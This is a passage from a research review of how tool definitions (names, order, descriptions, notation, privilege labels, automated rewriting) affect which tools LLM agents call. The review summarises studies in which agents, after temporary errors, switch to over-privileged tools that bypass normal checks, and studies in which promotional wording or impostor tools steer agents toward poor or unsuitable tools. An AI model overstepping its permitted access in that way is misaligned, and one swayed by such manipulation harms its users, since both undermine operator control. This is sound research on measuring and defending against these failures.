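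The wording of the request also affects which tool a model chooses. For the code-change task, half the requests gave the repository's owner and name separately, and half gave them as a single path, such as `cedar-labs/web-dashboard`. When the request gave them separately, all five models favoured separate `owner` and `repo` fields. With a path, this preference weakened for every model, and Qwen switched to favouring the single `repository` field. The models apparently tend to choose the schema that fits the information they already have.

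A third test gave one of two email tools an optional `cc` field for copying in another person. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models chose this tool about half the time and usually took whichever tool came first. When the user asked to copy someone in, all five models chose the tool with `cc` in every valid trial, even when it came second.

But a bad parameter name could make some models choose the wrong tool. When the tool with `cc` also used `recipient_id` instead of `to`, Gemini and Qwen still chose it every time, but GPT-5.4 mini, Claude and DeepSeek chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials. In the rest, they called the tool that could not send a copy.

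### The advantage of being first

The order in which tools are listed matters most when the tools are identical. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two copies of a function from BFCL, distinguished only by a 1 or a 2 at the end of the name. GPT-4.1 correctly called the first copy in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B correctly called the first in 76.7% of cases and the second in none.

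Newer models also favor the tool listed first. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) found that identical tools got about 72 percentage points more of the calls when they came first, for both GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini. In a two-tool list, the first tool would get about 86% of the calls. In Li and colleagues' order-placing task, all five models chose the first of two tools in 92% to 100% of trials when only the tool or server names differed.

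A model doesn't always favour the same position in a list of tools. In an exploratory experiment by Wang, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. The same model chose the first tool in every trial when Li and colleagues varied the names or descriptions in the order-placing task. The two studies used different tools, requests and settings, and neither explains the reversal.

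Order has much less effect when only one tool is right. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), models chose from 15 tools listed in five different orders. For instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters, accuracy stayed near 100% at each position, apart from occasional drops when a tool with a long name came last. Those tests used small models and evidently easy choices, but they are consistent with the result for the `cc` field. Position seems to matter mainly when several tools suit the request equally well.

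Anyone comparing two similar tools could easily mistake the effect of position for the effect of a better description if the test always shows the tools in the same order. A deployed application could spread calls among equivalent tools by shuffling their order, but it would lose some of the savings from the stable order that the MCP specification recommends.

### Real services that do the same job

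In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied existing services instead of writing matched pairs. They selected ten groups of five services from RapidAPI, a marketplace for web services, including groups for weather forecasts and language detection. For each group, they wrote 100 requests that any of the five services could answer, and showed each request with five rotations of the list so that every service came first once.

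To measure how uneven the choices were, they compared each service's share of the calls, *Pᵢ*, with an equal share:

δ = ½ Σ*ᵢ* |*Pᵢ* − 1/*K*|

*K* is the number of services, and δ is the proportion of calls that would have to move to make the shares equal. With five services, a δ of 0.37 could mean that one service got 57% of the calls and the other four shared the rest. The same formula measures the effect of order when it is applied to positions in the list instead of services.

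Across seven models, average δ ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for services and from 0.17 to 0.50 for positions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had the weakest preferences between services and the strongest between positions, which again suggests that models rely on order when the definitions give them little reason to prefer one service. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the strongest preferences between services. Most of the models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, tended to favour the same services, so a service that one model neglected could also lose calls from the others.

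Blankenstein and colleagues could only partly explain these preferences. The best predictor was how closely a service's description matched the meaning of the request, but the correlation was at most 0.41. The seven features they measured, including length, age and number of parameters, together explained less than 40% of the variation in each model's selection rates. With only 50 services, they could have missed weaker patterns.

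Blankenstein and colleagues also replaced parts of the definitions with random text. Scrambling descriptions changed the models' choices more than scrambling names did, and scrambling only the parameter descriptions changed them least. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the large schema effects that Li and colleagues found, because they altered the names and layout of the parameters, which Blankenstein and colleagues left readable.

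Some preferences may come from training. Blankenstein and colleagues continued training Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly mentioned one language-detection service. The model then chose that service 12.8% of the time, up from 0.6%. This was still below the 20% that an even split would give, so familiarity was only part of the explanation.

The proposed remedy was to have a second model, Qwen3-14B, list the tools that could answer the request, and then to pick one at random. The second model almost never included an unsuitable tool, though it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. For GPT-4.1 mini, the average of the two δ values fell from 0.38 to 0.09. This makes selection fairer, but a random choice sends as many calls to a slow or expensive service as to a good one. An operator with data on price and reliability could use it to choose better.

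### Rewriting one description in a group of five

Better descriptions can get a tool called much more often. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether fixing the smells they had found in their survey would affect selection. They used only GPT-4o mini and replaced every tool's name with a random identifier, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of names.

For the first test, they wrote versions of ten servers' descriptions, each good or poor in one respect, and then made 1,000 requests. The table gives the share of requests for which the model selected each version.

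| What varied | Good version | Poor version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality (what the tool does and when to use it) | 17.8% | 6.2% | 11.6 |
| Accuracy (agreement with the code) | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.8 |
| Completeness (parameters, results and side effects) | 14.3% | 8.4% | 5.9 |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.5 |

The eight shares add up to 89.4%, so all eight versions probably competed for each request, which would make an equal share 12.5%. The conciseness result, a difference of 106 selections to 91, could easily be due to chance, although Wang and colleagues report it as statistically significant.

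Functionality mattered most when requests were brief, such as "Read file", where it made a difference of 14.2 points. The effect of completeness grew as requests became more detailed, from 3.6 points for the briefest to 8.3 for the most detailed. When a user names a file's exact location, an explanation of the tool's path parameter is more relevant to the choice.

GPT-4o mini could not check whether a description matched the code, so accuracy itself can't have affected which tool it chose. The accurate descriptions probably explained their functions and parameters more precisely, and equally precise but false ones might have been chosen just as often.

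The second test was closer to a real market. Wang and colleagues collected ten groups of five existing servers with similar functions and rewrote one server's description in each group. The model chose the rewritten server 72% of the time on average, compared with 20% for an equal split. This share ranged from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems. In the logit formula, ignoring order, choosing one of five tools 72% of the time corresponds to β ≈ 2.3, somewhat more than the median effect of descriptions in Li and colleagues' later experiment.

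An equal split isn't the best comparison, however, because *BiasBusters* showed that models rarely divide their calls equally. Some of the servers might have been popular before the rewrite, and a count of how often the model chose each server with its original description would have shown whether they were. Wang and colleagues also don't describe rotating the list, so position may have affected some of the results. The advantage was large in all ten groups, though, so neither problem is likely to explain all of it.

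### When praise wins the call

A description can also attract calls without giving any useful information. Faghih and colleagues took pairs of identical BFCL functions, edited one description in each pair, and tested each pair in both orders. Adding one sentence claiming that the function was the best choice made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use it more than seven times as often as the unedited copy. With several edits combined, GPT-4.1 used the edited version about 12 times as often, and Qwen2.5-7B about 11 times as often.

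These ratios compare use of the edited copy with use of the unedited copy, not with the edited copy's own earlier use. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used each copy in about 47% of cases, averaged over the two orders. With the combined edits, the edited copy rose to 75.6% and the unedited copy fell to 6.2%. Use of the edited copy therefore rose by about 60%, and most of the large ratio comes from the drop in use of the unedited copy.

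Other edits had smaller effects that varied between models. A claim that developers actively maintained the function gave it a ratio of about 4.3 to 1 with GPT-4.1 and 1.8 to 1 with Qwen. Mentioning a famous company helped with GPT-4.1 but made almost no difference with Qwen. Professional language and translations had little effect on either model.

None of these edits made the models noticeably better at the task. GPT-4.1 made a correct call to at least one of the two functions in 81.0% of cases with identical descriptions and 80.6% with the combined edits. GPT-4.1 correctly used functions with example calls 1.13 times as often as the competing functions, and Qwen did so 1.6 times as often, but neither model's overall accuracy improved. A preference for definitions with examples therefore isn't evidence that the examples help the model fill in arguments. These BFCL items are simple, though,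 so examples could still help with harder tools.

Wang's study, first posted in May 2026, separated praise from information more carefully. Each trial offered GPT-5.4 nano or GPT-5.4 mini two tools with descriptions of similar length. Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance, tested them on 11 applications for nano and 3 for mini, and then checked the results on a few others that had been held back.

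Combining four kinds of praise raised a tool's selection rate by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. Adding a checkable fact, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, raised it by 28 and 40 points, about the same as adding a single superlative, so verifiable claims had no extra effect. On the held-back applications, combined praise added 35 and 31 points, but no single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect. The results are provisional because two people had not finished checking whether any of the praise contained factual claims.

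Wang also tested praise on tools that could not do the job. When a tool covered the wrong region or language, neither model ever chose it, with or without praise. When a tool's numeric limit was too small, praise raised the share of trials in which nano chose it from 16% to 51%, and mini from 0% to 21%. In the worst case, a user had a 300 MB file and the tool accepted only 5 MB. Nano chose this tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. Wang separated numeric limits from other limits only after seeing the data, so this distinction needs a further test.

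Listing the limits in separate fields instead of prose, with no promotional text, raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%. Most of the gain came from weakening the effect of the praise, because nano already chose correctly 84% of the time when the limits were in prose without praise. In exploratory tests, a system prompt warning that some tools were commercial partners changed the choices of only one of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, while a "Sponsored" label reduced the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points for four of the five.

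These experiments show why selection rate is a poor measure of a tool definition's quality. A description can lead a model to choose a tool that is no better than the alternatives, or even one that will fail. Publishers could also exploit these preferences to promote poor or harmful tools. To find out whether a new description helps, developers should therefore measure correct calls and completed tasks, as Hasan and colleagues did, as well as how often the model picks the tool.

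In Wang's simple economic model, each publisher gains by adding praise to its tool's description, whatever the others do, but if they all add it, their shares return to where they began. A registry could remove this incentive by keeping promotional text out of the definitions that models read.

### Labelling tools with their privileges

Tools that can complete the same task may differ in how much damage they could do. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of how agents choose between such tools. Each of its 544 scenarios has three ordinary tools and three with more power than the task needs. In one, the user asks the agent to change an employee's listed manager. An ordinary tool makes the change through the personnel system, while a more powerful one writes directly to the database and skips the usual checks.

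Yang and colleagues also made the ordinary tools fail at first with temporary errors, such as a lost connection. They counted how often each of 11 models used a powerful tool while at least one ordinary tool remained untried. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B but below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Failures made this much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in only 5 scenarios, but in another 13 after trying one ordinary tool and another 35 after trying two.

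Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (October 2026) tested privilege labels in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They added a note to each tool's description giving its type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. A tool that updated one personnel record might be labelled "write, cost 3/10", and one that overwrote the database "administer, cost 8/10". They ran all 544 scenarios on eight models and compared the labels with an instruction to use the least powerful suitable tool. As a control, they used notes in the same format that gave only the tool's response time.

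The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model with the largest improvement. "Premature use" means calling a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones, and "safe completion" means finishing the task without calling a powerful tool.

| What the model received | Premature use | Any use of a powerful tool | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
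| Response times | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels halved premature use of powerful tools, but mostly by delaying it. In one scenario, the agent without labels tried one ordinary tool, got an error and turned to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools once before turning to a powerful one. With both labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked.

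The benchmark's design probably favours the instruction, which tells the model to retry a failed tool or try others with the same privileges before using a more powerful one. In these scenarios a second attempt with an ordinary tool always succeeds, but real failures often last longer. Combining the labels with the instruction produced more safe completions than the instruction alone for five of the six models that used powerful tools prematurely at least 5% of the time and continued to respond sensibly after an error. The exception was GPT-5.2, which completed 68.9% of scenarios safely with the instruction alone and 65.8% with both.

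Fewer risky calls don't always mean a better agent. Labels reduced premature use by Llama-3.1-8B from 12.9% to 3.9%, but its task completion rate also fell, from 82.0% to 45.2%. This was partly because the number of scenarios in which it called a nonexistent tool rose from 96 to 296. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool under any condition, but without extra information it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported the failure to the user.

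In a smaller test with two Qwen models, replacing 30% of the cost labels with random numbers preserved most of their benefit. The test didn't cover deliberately false labels, and a publisher that wants more calls has a reason to give its own tool a low cost. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend that labels come from a trusted source and that software outside the model continue to enforce access limits. MCP's optional annotations can already carry similar information, but Parkinson and colleagues found no study of whether agents use them.

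## Experiments on names and notation

When several tools can do the same job, wording can determine which one a model calls. When only one tool is right, new names or a different written format can still affect performance, even if the definition contains the same information. This happens mainly with small models and models trained on one fixed set of names. Compact alternatives to JSON usually lower accuracy and often don't save tokens.

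### Scrambled and shuffled names

*RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, January 2024) was the first systematic test. It used 105 requests and 568 tools, and changed the names of tools and parameters but not the descriptions. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three university students chose the right tool.

| Names | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.2 | 80.0 | 88.6 |
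| Some misspelt | 59.1 | 77.1 | 88.6 |
| Some reversed or replaced with random letters | 69.5 | 84.3 | 88.6 |
| Tool names shuffled, or parameters shuffled and added | 56.2 | 60.0 | 85.7 |
| Tool and parameter changes combined | 53.3 | 58.1 | 85.7 |

Replacing names with random letters did not lower GPT-4's score, so the model could evidently rely on descriptions when names were meaningless. Shuffling the names lowered its score by 20 points because each tool then had another tool's name. Changing parameter names barely affected which tool the model chose, so the shuffled tool names probably caused most of that drop.

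Misspelled tool names hurt GPT-3.5 more than random letters did because the GPT models tended to correct the spelling, writing `predict_age`, which didn't exist, when the tool was called `predOict_aTge`. These corrections caused about a third of GPT-3.5's wrong choices at this level and 29% of GPT-4's. Schema enforcement would now prevent this error.

*Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, October 2024) traced part of the problem to training. A model that has learned to give `timeout` as a whole number of seconds may keep doing so when a new tool's description asks for text such as "10s". When the researchers replaced all the names in one benchmark with random strings, the accuracy of xLAM-1B, a small model trained for function calling, dropped considerably, even though the descriptions still explained everything.

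Their remedy was to use random names during training, so that the model had to rely on the descriptions. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model trained this way averaged 74.9 out of 100 across five benchmarks. The comparable xLAM model, from the same family and trained on much of the same data, averaged 67.7. Random names may not explain the whole difference, because the new training set also included 7,500 extra examples in which no tool fitted.

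### Small models in 2026

Some newer small models depend much less on names. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (October 2026) replaced every tool and parameter name in 2,501 single-turn BFCL items with a neutral label, so that `religion.get_origin(religion="Buddhism")` became `function_02(arg_01="Buddhism")`. Accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 82.0% for Qwen3.5-4B, and from 63.7% to 61.5% for the older Qwen2.5-3B.

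*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models in May, all but one with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Typos in requests and rewordings of requests or descriptions reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Misleading names, combined with notes about each tool's price or speed, reduced it by about 40%, and larger models didn't reliably do better.

Tajdini and colleagues adapted these tests. They gave the correct tool a new name and added a costlier or slower copy that kept the old name. The user asked for the cheaper or faster option, so only the renamed tool was right. Qwen2.5-3B's score fell from 63.7% to 24.2%, apparently because it kept calling the tool with the familiar name. Qwen3.5-4B's score fell only from 84.2% to 83.1%. Qwen3.5-4B is newer and reasons before answering, and the experiment doesn't show which of these made the difference.

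A model trained on a single set of names can still fail when they change. AgentLM-7B learned to shop on a simulated website using two actions, `search` and `click`. When Tajdini and colleagues renamed them `find` and `press`, its average score fell from 78.9 to 5.5 out of 100. Further training with varied names raised its score with the new names to 76.0. But when they swapped the two original names, so that `search` meant click and `click` meant search, the model scored zero both before and after the extra training.

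There is little evidence on the largest current models. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, a security study from November, found that an impostor tool could attract calls from DeepSeek V3, Gemini and Qwen3.7 Max even under an unrelated name. It did so most often when its name, description and schema all fitted the task.

### Renaming tools to suit a small model

If a small model leans on names, a developer can give it names it already favours. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, proposed a method called PA-Tool, which finds such names in three steps:

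1. The model reads a tool's description, without the name, and suggests 32 names.
2. Software scores each suggestion by counting how many of the others closely resemble it.
3. The suggestion with the highest score becomes the tool's new name. If several tie, the winner is the one closest to the name the model gives when it always picks its most likely next token.

The method then does the same for each parameter. The score, which Lee and colleagues call peakedness, is

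φ(*sᵢ*) = number of other suggestions *sⱼ* with *d*(*sᵢ*, *sⱼ*) ≤ 0.2ℓ

Here *d* is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one name into the other, and ℓ is the length of the longest suggestion. If the longest suggestion has 15 characters, two names count as similar when they are at most three edits apart. The idea comes from research on detecting memorised text, which models tend to reproduce with little variation. Software translates the new names back into the old ones when the model makes a call, so the tools don't change.

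Lee and colleagues tested the names on the original RoTBench tools and on MetaTool, a benchmark with 4,287 cases and 199 tools. The table gives the percentage of correct choices with the old and new names.

| Model | RoTBench | MetaTool: similar tools | MetaTool: no suitable tool | MetaTool: several tools needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.4 → 18.1 | 48.7 → 50.0 | 83.6 → 86.2 | 75.1 → 72.6 |
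| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 → 55.2 | 59.6 → 64.1 | 78.3 → 88.2 | 78.3 → 84.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.2 → 62.9 | 55.0 → 65.7 | 43.6 → 60.6 | 79.1 → 80.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 → 68.6 | 61.5 → 70.4 | 53.5 → 66.0 | 78.7 → 88.3 |

The RoTBench gains are 6 to 11 cases out of 105. The number of cases with both the right tool and the right parameters rose by only 1 to 3.

The scoring formula probably adds little. Using the model's most frequent suggestion instead gave average MetaTool scores within about a point of PA-Tool's for all four models. For Llama-3.1-8B, names written by two human annotators also scored close to PA-Tool's. Many of the original MetaTool names were brand names or obscure in other ways. For example, PA-Tool renamed `Figlet`, a tool that turns text into ASCII lettering, to `ascii_converter`. People who compared the names without knowing their source preferred the new one about half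 the time and the old one about a tenth of the time. Much of the benefit may therefore come from replacing obscure names with ordinary descriptive ones.

Renaming also helped after fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task), though sometimes by less. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 2,500 MetaTool examples and tested it on RoTBench and on MetaTool cases not used in training.

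| Llama-3.1-8B | RoTBench | MetaTool: similar tools | MetaTool: no suitable tool | MetaTool: several tools needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old names | 58.1 | 65.2 | 55.1 | 79.8 |
| New names | 68.6 | 72.7 | 67.2 | 89.9 |
| Fine-tuned, old names | 61.0 | 71.2 | 57.1 | 82.8 |
| Fine-tuned, new names | 65.7 | 72.7 | 57.1 | 89.9 |

On these four tests, the model did at least as well with new names alone as with new names and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning helped on a fifth test, which involved choosing a tool to suit a particular kind of user. The model scored 80.8% on it with both and 75.9% with new names alone.

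Schema enforcement is a strong alternative to renaming because it also stops a model from inventing tool names. On RoTBench, enforcement raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 49.5% to 78.1%, while renaming raised it to 55.2%. With enforcement on, new names improved tool selection for one of the four models, Llama-3.2-3B, and parameter results for three. When no tool was suitable, however, enforcement lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score from 83.6% to 60.9%.

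Larger models gained less from new names. On RoTBench, GPT-4.1 mini got four more cases right, Gemini 2.5 Flash two more and Llama-3.3-70B one fewer. Renaming can still help a stronger model, since GPT-4.1 mini improved from 72.2% to 84.3% on MetaTool requests that needed several tools. But for developers using such a model, choosing clear names and testing them is probably enough.

### Compact alternatives to JSON

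JSON uses many tokens for quotation marks, braces and repeated field names. Two recent notations are designed to use fewer. TOON (Token-Oriented Object Notation) uses indentation for nested fields and tables for lists of similar objects. TRON (Token Reduced Object Notation) keeps most of JSON but defines a repeated structure only once. For example, after the line `class A: type,description`, a parameter can be written as `A("number","Sum to convert")`.

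Here is a shortened currency converter in JSON:

```json
{"name":"convert_currency","description":"Converts a sum of money.","parameters":{"type":"object","properties":{"amount":{"type":"number"},"from_currency":{"type":"string"},"to_currency":{"type":"string"}},"required":["amount","from_currency","to_currency"]}}
```

And in TOON:

```
name: convert_currency
description: Converts a sum of money.
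parameters:
  type: object
  properties:
    amount:
      type: number
    from_currency:
      type: string
    to_currency:
      type: string
  required[3]: amount,from_currency,to_currency
```

By a rough count, the JSON takes 55 tokens and the TOON 60. The same JSON with indentation and line breaks would take about 110. For a small nested definition like this one, removing the spaces and line breaks from indented JSON therefore saves just as many tokens as switching to TOON.

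In *Notation Matters*, Kutschka and Geiger (2026) tested both notations in May on four benchmarks, including about 2,040 BFCL tasks. They used four open models, one of them both with and without reasoning. Each prompt explained the notation and showed the form of a valid response. In the reading test, tool definitions and results were in the new notation, but the model still wrote its calls in JSON. The table gives BFCL accuracy in this test, with the change in total tokens relative to JSON in brackets.

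| Model | JSON | TOON | TRON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 88.8% | 52.7% (+8%) | 82.9% (+5%) |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 93.0% | 90.2% (+12%) | 66.3% (+18%) |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 93.3% | 63.1% (−38%) | 49.6% (−60%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 82.7% | 51.1% (0%) | 42.3% (+1%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 85.5% | 81.5% (+16%) | 76.9% (+21%) |

Every model did worse with both notations, and most used more tokens. A BFCL task offers only a few tools, so TRON has little repetition to remove, and its class definitions add more tokens than they save.

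TRON's 60% token saving for Qwen3 with reasoning off is misleading. Compact definitions can't explain it, because the definitions were the same with reasoning on, when TRON used 18% more tokens. The model probably wrote much less, and it got just over half the tasks wrong. This result accounts for much of the paper's headline saving of up to 27%, which is this model's average over four benchmarks. Its average saving on the other three was about 15%.

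Compact notations do better when there are many similar tools. On MCPToolBench++, where a task can involve up to 32 tools, TOON saved nearly 30% of tokens and TRON about 10%. Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 percentage points with TOON and 17 with TRON. Kutschka and Geiger suggest that removing punctuation helped by reducing distracting clutter. But Mistral had scored only 8.3% with JSON, against 30.7% for Qwen3 with reasoning on, so the original prompt may have been unusually hard for it.

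### Reading a notation and writing it

In a second test, the models also had to write their calls in the new notation. The table compares BFCL accuracy in the two tests for three of the models.

| Model | Reads TOON | Reads and writes TOON | Reads TRON | Reads and writes TRON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 52.7% | 57.1% | 82.9% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 90.2% | 57.7% | 66.3% | 52.2% |
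| Llama 4 Scout | 81.5% | 55.9% | 76.9% | 55.0% |

Qwen3 lost about 3 points when it read TOON and another 32 when it also wrote TOON. Mistral lost 36 points from reading TOON and recovered slightly when it also wrote it. In both notations, most models scored close to zero on tasks that required several calls at once. BFCL has 400 of these single-turn parallel tasks, so this failure could explain most of the loss from writing. All three models used 8% to 25% more tokens than with JSON.

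Errors in writing calls matter more in longer tasks, because the agent has to try again whenever the software can't parse a call. On MCP-Universe, Qwen3 with reasoning turned on used 41% more tokens when it read and wrote TOON than with JSON, and it completed about 2 of 176 tasks instead of 10.

Kutschka and Geiger attribute these losses largely to training data, which contains far more tool calls in JSON than in any newer notation. Training on TOON or TRON might therefore close the gap, so their results don't show that JSON is inherently easier for models. Developers who use a provider's built-in tool calling can't easily switch, because the provider's software formats the tool definitions and returns calls only as JSON.

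The study didn't include any frontier models, which may cope better with unfamiliar notations. Kutschka and Geiger cite a 2026 experiment by McMillan in which 11 models, some of them frontier models, wrote database queries from information in JSON, YAML, Markdown or TOON. Across 9,649 trials, the format had no significant overall effect on accuracy, although individual models' results changed by −7.7% to +2.7%. However, the models only had to read TOON and didn't write tool calls in it.

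## Experiments on automatic rewriting of tool definitions

Rewriting definitions by hand is slow, and a large company may have hundreds of tools, so researchers have built systems in which a language model rewrites the definitions. The four main systems all improved calls in their developers' own tests, usually by a few percentage points and sometimes by far more. The largest gains came where the original definitions were bloated or incomplete, so part of the improvement came from repairs that a careful developer would have made anyway. When other researchers tested one of the systems, it made some newer models perform slightly worse.

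### The common procedure

Most of the systems repeat a cycle of four steps:

1. Collect evidence about a tool, such as its documentation, its responses to trial calls or a log of an agent's mistakes.
2. Have a model revise the definition in light of that evidence.
3. Run an agent on a set of requests with the revised definition.
4. Keep the revision if the agent's calls improve, and otherwise go back to the previous version.

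Li, You and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Context Optimization for Tool Calling via Hierarchical LLMs-as-editors*, write the goal as a formula. (This is an Amazon team, not the one behind the email-tool experiments.)

*D*\* = arg max over *D* of E*ₓ*[*R*(*M*(*D*, *x*))]

*D* is the set of definitions, *x* is a request, *M* is the agent's model and *R* scores the resulting call. The best definitions are those with the highest average score. Which definitions score highest depends on the model and the test requests as well as the tools, so the best definitions for one model may not be the best for another.

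### From an error message to a new definition

Suppose the travel company's currency server starts to charge different rates for cards and cash, and nobody updates the definition of `convert_currency`. A customer asks what 250 dollars is worth in euros, and the agent makes the usual call. The call satisfies the schema, but the server answers "Missing required parameter: rate_type". A repair program could then proceed as follows:

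1. It repeats the call with `"rate_type": "standard"`. The server rejects this and replies that the value must be `card` or `cash`.
2. It tries `card` and gets a converted sum.
3. It adds `rate_type` to the schema's list of required fields, along with this entry:

```json
"rate_type": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["card", "cash"],
  "description": "Rate to apply. Use card unless the customer mentions cash."
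}
```

4. It reruns the failed request, as well as some that worked before the server changed.

The error messages included the parameter and its allowed values, but not which value most customers want, so the second sentence of the description is a guess that the developer should check. Strict schema enforcement would have made the original problem worse. The old schema forbids extra fields, so the model could not have added `rate_type` even after reading the error.

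In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a similar agent to correct StableToolBench, a benchmark built from RapidAPI services. Some of its schemas left out required parameters, listed parameters that the server did not accept or gave the wrong types, so a model could fail even when it chose the right tool and followed the schema.

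### Condensing long documentation

*EASYTOOL* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, January 2024), which introduced the earliest of the four systems, argued that tool documentation was often too long, inconsistent in format and short of usable examples. Documents in ToolBench, the predecessor of StableToolBench, averaged 2,530 tokens, including web addresses, prices and product codes.

EasyTool has ChatGPT rewrite each document in two stages. The first produces a short statement of what the tool and each of its functions do. The second lists the parameters and adds an example request, such as one for details of product 1954 from eBay in Germany, with the arguments it needs. The researchers ran the example calls to confirm they worked. The new text averaged 748 tokens, a 70% reduction. EasyTool doesn't go on to test and revise its definitions, and neither did Hasan and colleagues when they rewrote the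 MCP-Universe descriptions.

In a later version of the paper, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2025) tested EasyTool on 300 ToolBench requests that each needed several tools. The table gives the percentage of requests that the agent answered satisfactorily, as judged by GPT-4, when it used the original tool documents and when it used EasyTool's condensed versions.

| Model | First set (200 requests) | Second set (100 requests) |
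|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 24.0 → 68.5 | 6.0 → 37.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0 → 60.0 | 1.0 → 37.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.0 → 70.0 | 21.0 → 60.0 |
| GPT-4 | 42.0 → 76.0 | 50.0 → 64.0 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 → 83.0 | 63.0 → 71.0 |

Human annotators also checked the calls for a sample of 100 requests, which showed that the two stages fixed different problems. With the original documents, 8% of ChatGPT's calls were to tools that did not exist and 25% had invalid parameters. Condensed text without examples eliminated the invented tools but only reduced parameter errors to 21%. Adding one example reduced them to 6%, and three reduced them to 5%. GPT-4's parameter errors fell similarly, from 17% to 14% and then to 1%. This is some of the clearest evidence that example calls help models fill in arguments, although both models date from 2023.

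Later tests of EasyTool were less favourable. In *PLAY2PROMPT*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied EasyTool's published rewrites to StableToolBench. Three models gained 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points, but GPT-4o lost about 2. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 also did worse with EasyTool than with the original descriptions on StableToolBench, but better on RestBench, which uses the services of a film database and Spotify.

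Guo and colleagues blame prompts designed for older models. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o improved a great deal in Yuan and colleagues' own tests. The studies also used different agent programs and judged success differently. Guo and colleagues had already corrected the faulty schemas, too, which left less for any rewrite to improve.

### Learning by trying the tool

Fang and colleagues designed PLAY2PROMPT for tools with poor documentation and no labelled examples. It learns what a tool accepts by calling it:

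1. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, proposes a call. The system runs it and returns the result, and the model tries again if there was an error.
2. Once a call works, the model writes a request that the call would answer. Working backwards in this way means that each request comes with a known correct call.
3. The system scores each example and keeps the best ones.
4. The model rewrites the definition using the agent's mistakes on these examples. The system keeps the versions that produce the most correct calls and uses them to generate further versions.

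The scores for examples and definitions pull in opposite directions:

Score of an example = quality − agent's success with the original definition

Score of a definition = agent's average success on the examples

The system therefore looks for clear requests that the agent gets wrong, then for a definition that helps the agent get them right. *Towards Scalable and Generalizable Agentic Large Language Models* (Fang, 2026) describes a weather tool that took four attempts to call. The first call left out the web address, the second put the latitude in the wrong place, and the third used an invalid key.

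Fang and colleagues tested the method on 310 executable BFCL items and 790 StableToolBench requests. They also tested the rewritten definitions and the examples separately. Scores are percentages.

| Model and benchmark | Original | New definitions | New examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BFCL | 85.9 | 89.9 | 90.8 | 92.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, BFCL | 90.8 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 94.5 |
| GPT-3.5, BFCL | 87.0 | 89.0 | 91.9 | 92.5 |
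| Llama-3.1-8B, StableToolBench | 55.8 | 57.9 | 59.5 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, StableToolBench | 63.1 | 64.4 | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| GPT-3.5, StableToolBench | 60.7 | 63.5 | 65.3 | 65.9 |

Examples helped more than rewritten definitions in five of the six comparisons. Each example was a complete demonstration with a request, a call and an answer.

GPT-4o improved less, from 92.4% to 94.9% on BFCL and from 62.8% to 64.9% on StableToolBench. Nearly all of its BFCL gain came from one small category, which requires choosing between functions and making several calls. Its score there rose from 77.5% to 90.0%, while its changes in the other four categories almost cancelled out.

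The method helps more when the documentation is worse. In Fang's tests of six models, the average gain on BFCL was 5.0 points with the original definitions and 7.1 points with all parameter descriptions removed.

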